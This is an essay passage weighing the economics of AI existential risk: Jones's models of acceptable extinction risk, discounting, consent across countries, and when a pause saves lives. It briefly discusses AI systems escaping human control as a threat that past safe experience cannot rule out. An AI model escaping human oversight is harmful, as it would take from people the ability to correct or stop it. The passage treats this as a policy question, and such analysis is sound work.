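How fast to adopt a technology depends on how people learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) examines the case where people discover harms mainly by using AI, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. The FDA's idea of relying more on monitoring after approval follows the same logic. Gans's assumption is probably closer to the truth for a hiring tool or a diagnostic device.

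Neither safe experience nor incidents are a good way to learn about the risk of losing control of AI. A decade without incidents is reassuring only if the danger was present throughout. If only systems much more capable than today's could escape human control, we would learn little from years of safe experience with weaker ones, and an incident with a stronger one could come too late to learn from. In that case, waiting is valuable only if researchers use the time to find better evidence.

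### What the calculations leave out

In Jones's first model, the number of people and the length of the future don't affect how much risk is acceptable, because future people share both the gain and the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, since extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

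Giving the future more weight can justify accepting either less risk or more. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the largest acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. That result is a stronger reason to doubt the method than to accept a 91% risk, because it comes from adding up well-being across an enormous future, where a small change in the discount rate can outweigh everything else.

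Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on this kind of argument, because it could also justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today to reduce the risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's simulations also support this, even though they give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the best level of spending in his main case from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

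Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a risk aversion of 2, a doubling of consumption would justify a risk of up to 8%, so whoever chooses between these two guesses can determine whether the risk appears justified.

Jones replies that action does not require a precise estimate. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that even a 1% probability justifies measures that are "economically large and meaningful". This is a good reply when deciding whether to spend money on safety, because most plausible estimates lead to the same answer, but a poor one when deciding whether to release a system. A regulator who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% should act as if it were about 10%, rather than assume the lower figure because the risk is uncertain.

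**Consent.** Nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction the way a patient can refuse an implant. People would also accept different levels of risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 17% to double her consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 4%. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States approved a system with a 1% risk of killing everyone, about 96% of the expected deaths would be in other countries.

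Defenders of such a decision can argue that governments routinely impose risks without individual consent, for example by building roads, and that requiring everyone's agreement would let the most cautious person stop any technology. Elections give a government some right to take risks on behalf of its own citizens but not on behalf of anyone else, which is a strong reason to settle the largest risks by international agreement. The campaigners who want public support before anyone builds superintelligence are also asking for a form of consent.

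Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives, on average, as a 0.75% chance of extinction. A one-year pause would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent only half the deaths, the threshold would be just under 0.4 points. Both thresholds are probably too high, since most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children.

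Jones's second model gives a similar result. Suppose AI would raise growth to 10% and halve the death rate, but has a 10% risk of causing extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point, and waiting ten years if it lowers it to about 5%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of Jones's work for effective altruists, also calculated the best length of a pause. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

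A pause that leaves the risk unchanged leads to more deaths and has no benefit. Jones suggests that it may be best to wait until further delay would not make AI safer, and only then to ask whether the remaining risk is worth taking.
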